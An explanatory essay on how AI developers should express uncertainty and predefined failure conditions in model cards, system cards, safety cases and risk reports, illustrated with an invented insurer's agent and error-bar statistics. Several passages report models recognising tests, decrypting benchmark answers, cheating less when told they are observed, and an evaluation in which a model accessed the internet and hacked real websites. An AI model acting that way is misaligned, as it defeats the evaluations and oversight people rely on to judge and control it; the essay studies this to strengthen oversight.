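# Stating Uncertainty and Failure Conditions in AI Governance Documents, and Using Them to Decide Whether to Halt or Continue

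## The documents and the decisions they serve

Companies that build or run AI systems publish documents about what those systems can do, how they tested them, and what they will do if one proves dangerous. Some cover a single model in a few pages, while others approach two hundred pages and cover every important model a company runs, including models no customer has used. The shortest kind dates back to 2019. The first policy on catastrophic risk appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies wrote these policies voluntarily at first. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets similar expectations for the companies that sign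 it.

These documents all exist to help someone make a decision. A sentence like "the risk is low" is of little use to a product manager because it leaves out how sure the writer is and what the manager would have to see next month to change the decision.

### Five documents

A *model card* is a short document that describes a model's intended use, test results and limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of model cards as uneven and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

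With a major release, developers now tend to publish a *system card*, a longer report on what that release can do, how it was tested for safety, and what safeguards are meant to prevent harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, the company's internal use of the models, their biological, chemical and cybersecurity abilities, their ability to improve AI systems, and safeguards.

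Unlike those two documents, which don't have to contain an argument, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes two uses for safety cases: helping developers make high-stakes choices, such as whether to deploy, and helping regulators check compliance. Writing the argument out also lets colleagues and outsiders identify any step that does not hold.

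A safety case covers one system, whereas a *frontier safety framework* is a developer's company-wide policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. ("Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) METR counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both, and Cohere had neither. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Legislators use the frameworks as a point of reference, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes, so vague commitments in company policies may carry over into law.

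The newest of the five is the *risk report*, a periodic document in which a developer assesses the overall risk of its models and explains why it is going ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to one every three to six months. Because the reports are due at regular intervals rather than at each release, they can cover models that only employees use and safeguards that changed or lapsed since the previous report. For each danger, Anthropic has to estimate the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards, and say whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) also distinguishes *marginal risk*, the risk one developer adds given the risk that others' systems already pose, from the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

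In practice, these types of document overlap. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument about misaligned models (models that pursue ends their developers would reject) that is close to a safety case, though it isn't called one. The argument consists of eight numbered claims, many with a stated likelihood, followed by a list of ways it could be wrong.

### Six decisions

The documents feed a fairly small set of choices:

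- **Start or continue training.** The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) recommends assessing risk before development begins, since a thief or a leak can spread a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release.
- **Use a model internally.** Anthropic's August report covers a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 and meant for internal use only, as Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), recounts.
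- **Release it.** This includes the choice between a service the developer controls and a model anyone can download.
- **Restrict it.** Anthropic, for instance, runs automatic filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and exempts only trusted users.
- **Withdraw it.** A developer can do this only while it controls the copies. Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once they are public.
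- **Resume.** Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November, and somebody will have to decide when that pause can end.

Safeguards also differ by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sealed-off environments for research, close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse at scale after release.

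A framework connects a finding to one of these choices through a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches High, the company will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards are also required during development, regardless of any plans for release. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. By September it had decided that Astra was. *Path to Astra* says that, with suitable tools and access, the model could discover new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the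 first OpenAI model to be designated Critical, and the designation led to stronger safeguards.

Under Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories decide whether to proceed with development, release and use based on whether they judge the risks acceptable.

### From a claim to an action

An invented case shows what has to happen between a test result and a decision. An insurer uses an AI agent to update customer records. The agent handles 20,000 tasks a week, such as changing addresses or beneficiaries and correcting dates of birth. A failure is a change to a record that nobody authorised, such as overwriting a customer's postal address when asked only to change the phone number. Giving up and leaving the old number in place is a nuisance but does not count as a failure. The insurer tolerates 1 failure in 10,000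 tasks, or two a week on average.

The insurer's safety claim is that the agent stays within that rate. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* defines a safety claim as one that something is acceptably safe "relative to a specified risk and decision". The risk here is unauthorised changes, so the claim doesn't cover leaked medical details. The decision is whether to let the agent edit records, so the claim no longer applies if someone gives the agent the power to pay out insurance claims.

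A claim by itself stops nothing. Five more things have to be in place before it can:

| Link | The insurer's version | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about the system | The agent makes at most 1 unauthorised change in 10,000 tasks | Test results pile up and nobody knows what they support |
| The uncertainty of the claim | How far the true rate might lie above the measured one | A lucky test looks just like a safe agent |
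| A failure condition | An observation that the insurer agrees beforehand to treat as failure | Staff argue after every bad week about whether it was bad |
| Someone watching | Auditors who compare the agent's changes with customers' requests | The condition comes true and nobody finds out |
| Someone empowered to act | A manager who can cut off the agent's access to live records | The auditors send emails while the agent carries on |
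| An action fixed in advance | The agent loses that access and staff take over its queue | People under pressure to carry on choose the response |

The UK government's document has a good test for the third link. A threshold should consist of observations specific and testable enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether the system had met it. The document also acknowledges that no set of such observations will reliably catch every risk, so people still have to look at evidence outside that set.

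Companies do get monitoring wrong, even though it sounds like the easy part. Zvi points to an Anthropic evaluation in which the AI had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. A rule to stop such tests at the first break-in would not have helped, because nobody knew a break-in had happened.

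Signatories to the EU Code commit to assigning and documenting responsibility for risk, including responsibility for monitoring it, at every level of the organisation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, are told of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This arrangement makes it clear who decides, but it gives much of the decision to the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue.

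### Three things people mean by "uncertain"

Suppose the insurer's agent has a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and its failures are independent. It would average two failures a week, but about one week in seven would have none and about one in nineteen would have five or more, even if the agent never changed. This chance variation shrinks relative to the total as data accumulates. Over a year of 1.04 million tasks, the expected number of failures is 104, and chance would typically move that total by only about ten.

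More data of the same kind does not reduce uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. Perhaps the insurer tested the agent only on tidy records and has just bought a rival whose records are messy. A million more tests on tidy records would not show how the agent handles messy ones. METR faced a harder version of this problem when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both METR's researchers and Anthropic's significantly uncertain. Outside readers know less than either group, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

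The February risk report rates the danger from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", a verdict that combines the level of risk with the confidence in that level. Anthropic calls this danger inherently uncertain. Most of the uncertainty is about how the world works, so measuring test scores more precisely would hardly reduce it.

People often mistake disagreement about acceptable risk for uncertainty, because the two sound the same in a meeting. The insurer's head of operations may be content with two unauthorised changes a week, while its head of data protection may think that one wrongly altered beneficiary is too many. They can agree on every number and still disagree about what to do. Ziosi and colleagues, following the standard stages of risk management, put the choice of criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before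 anyone estimates likelihood or severity. This order matters in practice because a company that sets its tolerance after seeing the results can always find one that the results satisfy.

### When the argument fails and the system does not

The insurer's agent fails when it changes a record without authority, but the insurer's argument can fail for other reasons. For example, if the auditors discover that their log has been missing every change made at night, the claim of 1 in 10,000 loses its support, even if nothing bad happened at night.

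Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research and development as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR objected to the reasoning and evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to make a better argument. In August, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters on what people can get from a model, and revised its earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February report had listed those filters among the protections behind its rating, so the gap weakens its argument whether or not anyone exploited it.

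A developer does not always need to halt deployment when an argument fails. Sometimes it can repair the argument in a week, and sometimes the other evidence is strong enough to support the claim. But a developer that reacts only after harm occurs has ignored the failed argument, which was its earliest warning.

A model can also cross a threshold while the risk stays low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to come before the danger, so it will often go off when things look fine, which is when a company has most reason to explain it away. Zvi expects that if a model crosses a threshold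 in a way that seems harmless, the developer will move the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. Zvi would rather see developers honour the threshold even when they believe the case should not count and honouring it has real drawbacks, because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons to dismiss such cases.

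## Reporting how uncertain a test result is

If a developer doesn't record how far off a test result might be, nobody can tell whether a dismissed threshold crossing was really a false alarm. Model cards have included a place to report this uncertainty since they were introduced.

### What a model card was meant to contain

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document with nine sections. In the metrics section, developers state which performance measures they chose and why, along with the decision threshold, the score at which the output changes from no to yes. For instance, a filter for abusive comments might score each comment between 0 and 1 and delete those that reach the threshold. A lower threshold catches more abuse but deletes more innocent comments, so readers need to know the threshold to interpret an error rate. Developers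 also report variation in this section, such as a standard deviation or a confidence interval, and explain how they calculated it (for example, as the average of five runs). The final section lists caveats, including any groups of people missing from the test data.

None of this takes much space. The paper's one-page sample card for a smile detector gives error rates with 95% intervals, by age and sex, at a cut-off of 0.5.

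In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Most cards described how the model was trained, but only about one in six had anything under limitations or evaluation.

Large companies write far more, but the level of detail varies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had published about dangerous abilities. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, with human and AI scores for comparison. Google DeepMind gave moderate detail on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek reported nothing on R1. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", although OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, whose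 safety it had evaluated. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers' openness, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year.

Some recent model cards still give little detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card lists hallucinations, occasional slowness and the model's knowledge cutoff date in its limitations section, then refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more. None of those remarks would help anyone judge how far a test score might be wrong.

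### Too few tests

Suppose the insurer gives its agent 3,000 test tasks and finds no unauthorised change. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still get through 3,000 tasks without a failure about 5% of the time. If the true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the insurer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) recommended it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*.

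After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000, or 20 failures a week at the insurer's volume. The insurer tolerates two. To show a bound of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. The agent ordinarily does that many in a week and a half, but someone has to check every one. A single failure among the 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the insurer would then have to extend the test to about 47,000 tasks in total without a second failure.

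This test is hard to pass. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure, while an agent ten times safer has a 74% chance. An insurer that requires zero failures will therefore reject many agents that meet its tolerance. It can reject fewer of them by running a longer test and allowing a few failures.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, which is rarely true of test sets. Suppose the insurer's staff wrote 150 requests and had a language model reword each one 20 ways to reach 3,000. If the agent can handle "please update my phone number", it can probably handle the other 19 versions too, so the staff learn little from testing them. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated,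 from 0 to 1. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tests are worth about 286, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 95, or 210 failures a week. If the versions always succeed or fail together, the 3,000 tests are worth only 150, and the insurer can only exclude rates above 1 in 50. A run with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count only the 150 original requests.

The error bar on a benchmark score comes from similar reasoning. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% error bar extends about two standard errors on either side of p.

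| Result | Score | 95% error bar |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 16 | 81% | 54% to 96% |
| 19 of 38 | 50% | 34% to 66% |
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 4,000 of 5,000 | 80% | 78.9% to 81.1% |

The formula is unreliable for the smallest sample, which needs an exact method. Using ten times as many questions shrinks the error bar only to about a third of its size. If one model scores 80% on 500 questions and its successor scores 82%, chance could easily produce the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 accounts for this by describing the model's factual accuracy as slightly below its predecessor's but "within error bars".

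The 13 of 16 result comes from one scenario in a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. It is the number of participants who said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model, according to the system card passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The participants worked in teams, so their answers were probably not independent, which would make the true error bar even wider. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. For the model that got 400 of 500 right, tripling the standard error would widen the error bar to about ten points each way.

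The insurer's card could put all this in two sentences:

> In 3,000 tests, built from 150 separate requests, we saw no unauthorised change. Even if all 3,000 were independent, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 (95% upper bound), so we have not shown that the agent meets our tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

### Abilities the testers did not bring out

A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform at its best, which is called *elicitation*. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a model can do depends on its context, prompts, tools and surrounding systems. A careless test can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also score low on a weapons test if it refuses to answer, so Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

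METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the tests did not establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR concluded that it would need to build more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone. It still judged from past trends and some information from Anthropic that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than if METR had seen the model fail.

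For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. Its assessment relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR explained this plainly in text included in the system card. But in the summary at the front of the card, Anthropic wrote that external testing by METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Anyone who stopped there would think the outside check was more independent than it was.

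A useful statement about elicitation gives the effort and the access, so that readers can guess what a determined person with more of both might manage. For the insurer:

> Two testers spent five days trying to trick the agent into changing records, using only what a customer can type. They did not try forged documents, and an attacker with more time might find a method they missed.

### Tests unlike the job

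The insurer's bound of 1 in 1,000 covers only tidy records like those in its tests, so the card should mention the messy ones that came with the rival it bought:

> All test records came from our own database. We have not tested the agent on records from the company we acquired.

A mismatch is harder to spot when the test stands in for something nobody can try for real. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run campaigns to manipulate people, using the helpful-only version and simulated targets. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were not human and because the test appeared "saturated", meaning so easy for current models that a high score no longer indicates much. Saturation is a fair reason to discount a high score, though a low score would still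 have been reassuring. The use of simulated targets casts doubt on both high and low scores, because real people may be easier or harder to manipulate. If a developer records that doubt before the test, it can't be accused of inventing the doubt to dismiss an awkward result.

Sometimes a more realistic test exists but is expensive. For example, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory to measure how much AI models helped them with biology.

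The same model can also get different results in different settings. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it did better with the standing safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website. A business that builds on the model without those instructions should go by the result measured without them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are a single model under two names. Fable has the stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so a card has to state which of the two a test covered.

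### Models that recognise a test

Some cars have passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions. AI models now sometimes detect tests too, though no one programmed them to.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise or lower its score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to find obscure facts on the web, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. This makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that held back on a test of dangerous abilities would look less capable than it is, and one that behaved well only when observed would look safer than it is.

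In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and compared how often they cheated with and without a line at the top of the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the line is much blunter than any clue a model would normally meet. Even so, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the line in place would have underestimated its cheating on that task by a factor of about five. The 34% figure may also be too low, since the model could have suspected a test even without the line.

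Developers do report how often their models notice tests. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity in each transcript of its automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to have shaped a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, because the audit's results still hold if awareness only made the model more careful about formatting, but the results for almost half the transcripts are in doubt if it made the model leave out the behaviour the audit was looking for. In its August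 risk report, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes, but readers can't use that warning to work out how much to correct the scores.

The insurer can get a size by running the same jobs in two ways:

> We gave the agent 500 jobs labelled as tests and the same 500 presented as ordinary work. It skipped the identity check in 2% of the labelled jobs and 6% of the others, so we use the higher figure.

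### Changes after the test

System cards come out on release day, but testing happens earlier and often on an earlier version. METR (2026) published its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot of the model. METR discloses both the date and the use of an early snapshot, and refers readers to its newer assessment of research at Anthropic, which draws on much more internal information. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it evaluated the final version unless it says otherwise.

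The model can also stay the same while its use changes. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to its GPT-6 Astra system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works around the clock has many more chances to go wrong than a chatbot on the same model that waits for questions. A week earlier, OpenAI had added a note saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and an appendix gives Astra's results on the new versions.

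A dated list of changes lets readers track corrections. The list in the Claude Mythos 5 card includes a correction from 25 June 2026. Anthropic explained that it had described a grading change for one benchmark, but the published scores came from runs that didn't yet include that change.

The insurer's version needs a date, a version number and a promise about retesting:

> We ran these tests from 2 to 13 March on version 4.1. The supplier moved us to version 4.2 on 20 March. Readers should treat the results as out of date until we repeat the tests.

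### What readers take "very low" to mean

For many of the most serious risks, developers have no failure rate to report, so they use words instead. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

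Later experiments found the same problem among ordinary readers. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers what probability each of several sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. Their answers varied widely, partly in line with their views on climate change. They also read "very likely" as less likely than the scientists intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found the same shift towards the middle of the probability scale in 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

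Both professions now have official scales. The American one is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the climate panel (the IPCC) has its own:

| Wording | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
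| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but "unlikely" to a climate scientist, so an AI developer that uses these terms needs to say which scale it is using. In its August risk report, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. On the American intelligence scale, that could mean a chance as high as 20%.

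Neither scale separates low probabilities finely enough for catastrophic risks. A 1 in 100 chance of a disaster and a 1 in 100,000 chance call for very different decisions, but both are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale. A developer should state the probability as a number, even if it is a wide range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 over the next year", and say which event it refers to. A wide range doesn't suggest more precision than the developer has, and a word would rest on the same guess without showing it.

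The American directive also tells analysts not to state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the estimate in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. AI developers' verdicts often combine the two. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that the change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests came to light. Raising the rating is defensible, because someone who becomes less sure that a risk is tiny should usually rate it higher. But readers can't tell from the word "low" whether Anthropic's best guess rose or only the range around it widened. The difference between the two ratings matters enough that Anthropic had to correct the Mythos 5 card in June, because its summary rated this risk "low" and its detailed section rated it "very low".

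"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence without giving a probability, so it is true whether the chance is 1% or 90%. In August, before designating Astra Critical, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the model. The phrase was of some use there because readers could learn from it which way the company would lean while it was still unsure, but it would be uninformative on a card that attached no action to it.

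### How three companies word their doubts about biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and all three have admitted to doubts. Anthropic's wording here is from autumn 2026, while OpenAI's and Google's is from reports on models older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the two and added, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty". It came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November.

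OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it lacked "definitive evidence" that its ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company still treated the agent as High capability and activated the matching safeguards.

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data", but says it still makes them because they help it decide which scenarios to work on first.

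Anthropic was unsure which side of a threshold its model was on, OpenAI was unsure whether its model had crossed a threshold but acted as if it had, and Google was unsure how bad the harm would be. Because these doubts are about different things, comparing the three adjectives doesn't show which company was most worried. OpenAI's sentence is the most useful for a decision because it includes what the company did about its doubt.

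Anthropic's judgement rests largely on exercises with people. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, highlights this dependence on labour-intensive tests. These tests are closer to real use than a quiz, but they are slow and expensive, so the samples are small. In the exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered.

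Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably stays below the higher threshold, but doubts that this method will give warning when a model is about to cross it. The scores rise with each release, and each increase looks modest. Mowshowitz expects a step change at some point, when somebody finds a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back. The feasibility scale has seven unused points, enough to register a large jump, so if a new model brought the step change, the exercise might well catch it before release. It would be harder to catch if a user found the workaround months after the model went on sale, and the model's card would still show the old, reassuring score.

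Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. An error bar on the 3 out of 10 would not fix that, because readers would still need a cutoff to compare it with.

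## Choosing what will count as failure

Mowshowitz's complaint about the missing cutoff applies well beyond biology. A test result can't stop a release unless somebody has written down beforehand which result would. The insurer has the same gap. The first draft of its failure condition reads:

> We will suspend the agent if its error rate becomes unacceptable.

Everyone at the insurer can sign this because it doesn't commit them to anything. After a bad week, the insurer's managers could still argue about whether the rate was acceptable.

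### Five tests for a condition

A failure condition has to describe something people can observe. Auditors can count the wrong changes among the tasks they checked, so the condition should be about that count, not the agent's true error rate, which nobody ever sees.

A failure condition also needs a start date, a set period for each count to cover, and a deadline for each count. If there is no deadline, the condition can go unchecked for months without anyone breaking a rule.

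The condition should name who does the measuring. The team that runs the agent saves money on every task the agent takes over, so the insurer gives the job to its auditors.

The hardest requirement is that the condition should be met before the harm, or at least most of it, happens. A wrong beneficiary does no financial damage until the insurer pays a claim, so a weekly check will usually find it in time. A wrong postal address is more urgent, because a letter with medical details might go out the next morning. In such cases, the insurer can watch a precursor, a more common event that tends to come before failures. Its agent skips the identity check in 6% of ordinary jobs, or about 1,200 a week. If the agent became a fifth worse at everything, skipped checks would rise to 1,440 a week, far more than chance could explain, but unauthorised changes would rise only from 2 a week to 2.4, which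 the auditors would need about a year to notice.

Finally, two people reading the same data should agree on whether the condition was met, as the UK government's document recommends for thresholds. The insurer can test this by having two auditors separately mark the same fifty changes. Suppose a customer writes, "I've moved in with my daughter," and the agent updates the address and also makes the daughter the emergency contact. If only one auditor marks that as a failure, the definition needs to specify whether such changes count.

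The second draft passes all five tests:

> From 6 April, the audit team compares each week's changes with the customers' requests and reports by noon the following Tuesday. A change is unauthorised if it alters a field that the customer did not ask us to change. Doubtful cases count as unauthorised. The agent has failed if the team finds five or more unauthorised changes in a week, or more than 1,400 skipped identity checks. The manager on duty then cuts off its access to live records the same day.

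An agent that makes unauthorised changes at exactly the rate the insurer tolerates would still make five or more in about one week in nineteen, so the insurer has accepted two or three false alarms a year.

AI developers can tighten their wording in the same way. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns models that could replace one of "a small number" of world-leading specialists. One footnote gives hundreds as an example of a small number, and another sets the baseline for comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because if Anthropic compared each model with the one before it, a long series of small improvements might never cross the threshold.

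### What to measure

A condition can be about what a system is able to do, how much risk someone estimates it poses, whether its safeguards work, or how much harm it has done. The insurer could use all four:

| Subject | The insurer's condition | When it would be met |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | In a test, the agent finds a way into the payments system | Before the agent goes live |
| Estimated risk | Analysts expect more than one wrongful payout a year | Whenever they redo the estimate |
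| Safeguard failure | The audit log is missing an hour of changes | Often before any harm |
| Harm | A customer loses money | Too late for that customer |

Most frontier safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 edition of its framework sets them for misuse (such as help with weapons and cyberattacks), AI research, and models that might undermine human control.

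The main advantage of these thresholds is that a developer can test for them before anyone gets hurt. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one test in which novices attempt the core steps of a simulated biological attack with or without a model, and researchers compare the two groups' success rates.

The approach depends on good tests, and Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned that evaluations were not on track for the role that such commitments give them. Developers justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities fall below some level, which requires a test that the model fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that such tests are becoming scarce and suggests measuring models on unsolved problems as one option. That would help detect new abilities, but a model's failure would be less reassuring,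 because every human expert has failed to solve those problems too.

**Estimated risk.** A risk estimate can take into account both a model's capability and its safeguards. This matters to decision-makers because a very capable model behind strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one that anyone can download. But the estimate relies on guesswork. Suppose the insurer's agent makes 104 unauthorised changes a year. If 1 in 200 leads to a wrongful payout, the insurer should expect about one wrongful payout every two years. If 1 in 20 does, it should expect about five a year. An analyst with no data could defend either rate, and the choice decides whether the condition is met. One way to limit this problem is to use the estimate once, before testing, to choose a capability threshold, and then base decisions on that threshold. The threshold still depends on a guess, but nobody can adjust the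 guess after seeing the results.

**Safeguard failures** are often the easiest conditions to check, and they require no estimate of how dangerous a model is. For example, a developer can confirm that a log is missing without assessing the agent. But a safeguard can fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's classifiers did for eleven months, so it needs regular checks. The developer must also decide what happens after a failure. Anthropic has committed to keep its practices in line with what its risk reports describe, or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report, which can be up to six months away. This is a commitment to disclose failures, so a developer that wants a failure to restrict a model has to add that requirement.

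**Counts of harm** are the hardest measure to dispute, but also the last to become available. They suit frequent, reversible failures, where responding to the first few cases can prevent many more. They can't serve as the main protection against a catastrophe, because even a threshold of one is crossed only after a catastrophe has happened. Regulators still rely on them heavily, through legal definitions of a reportable incident.

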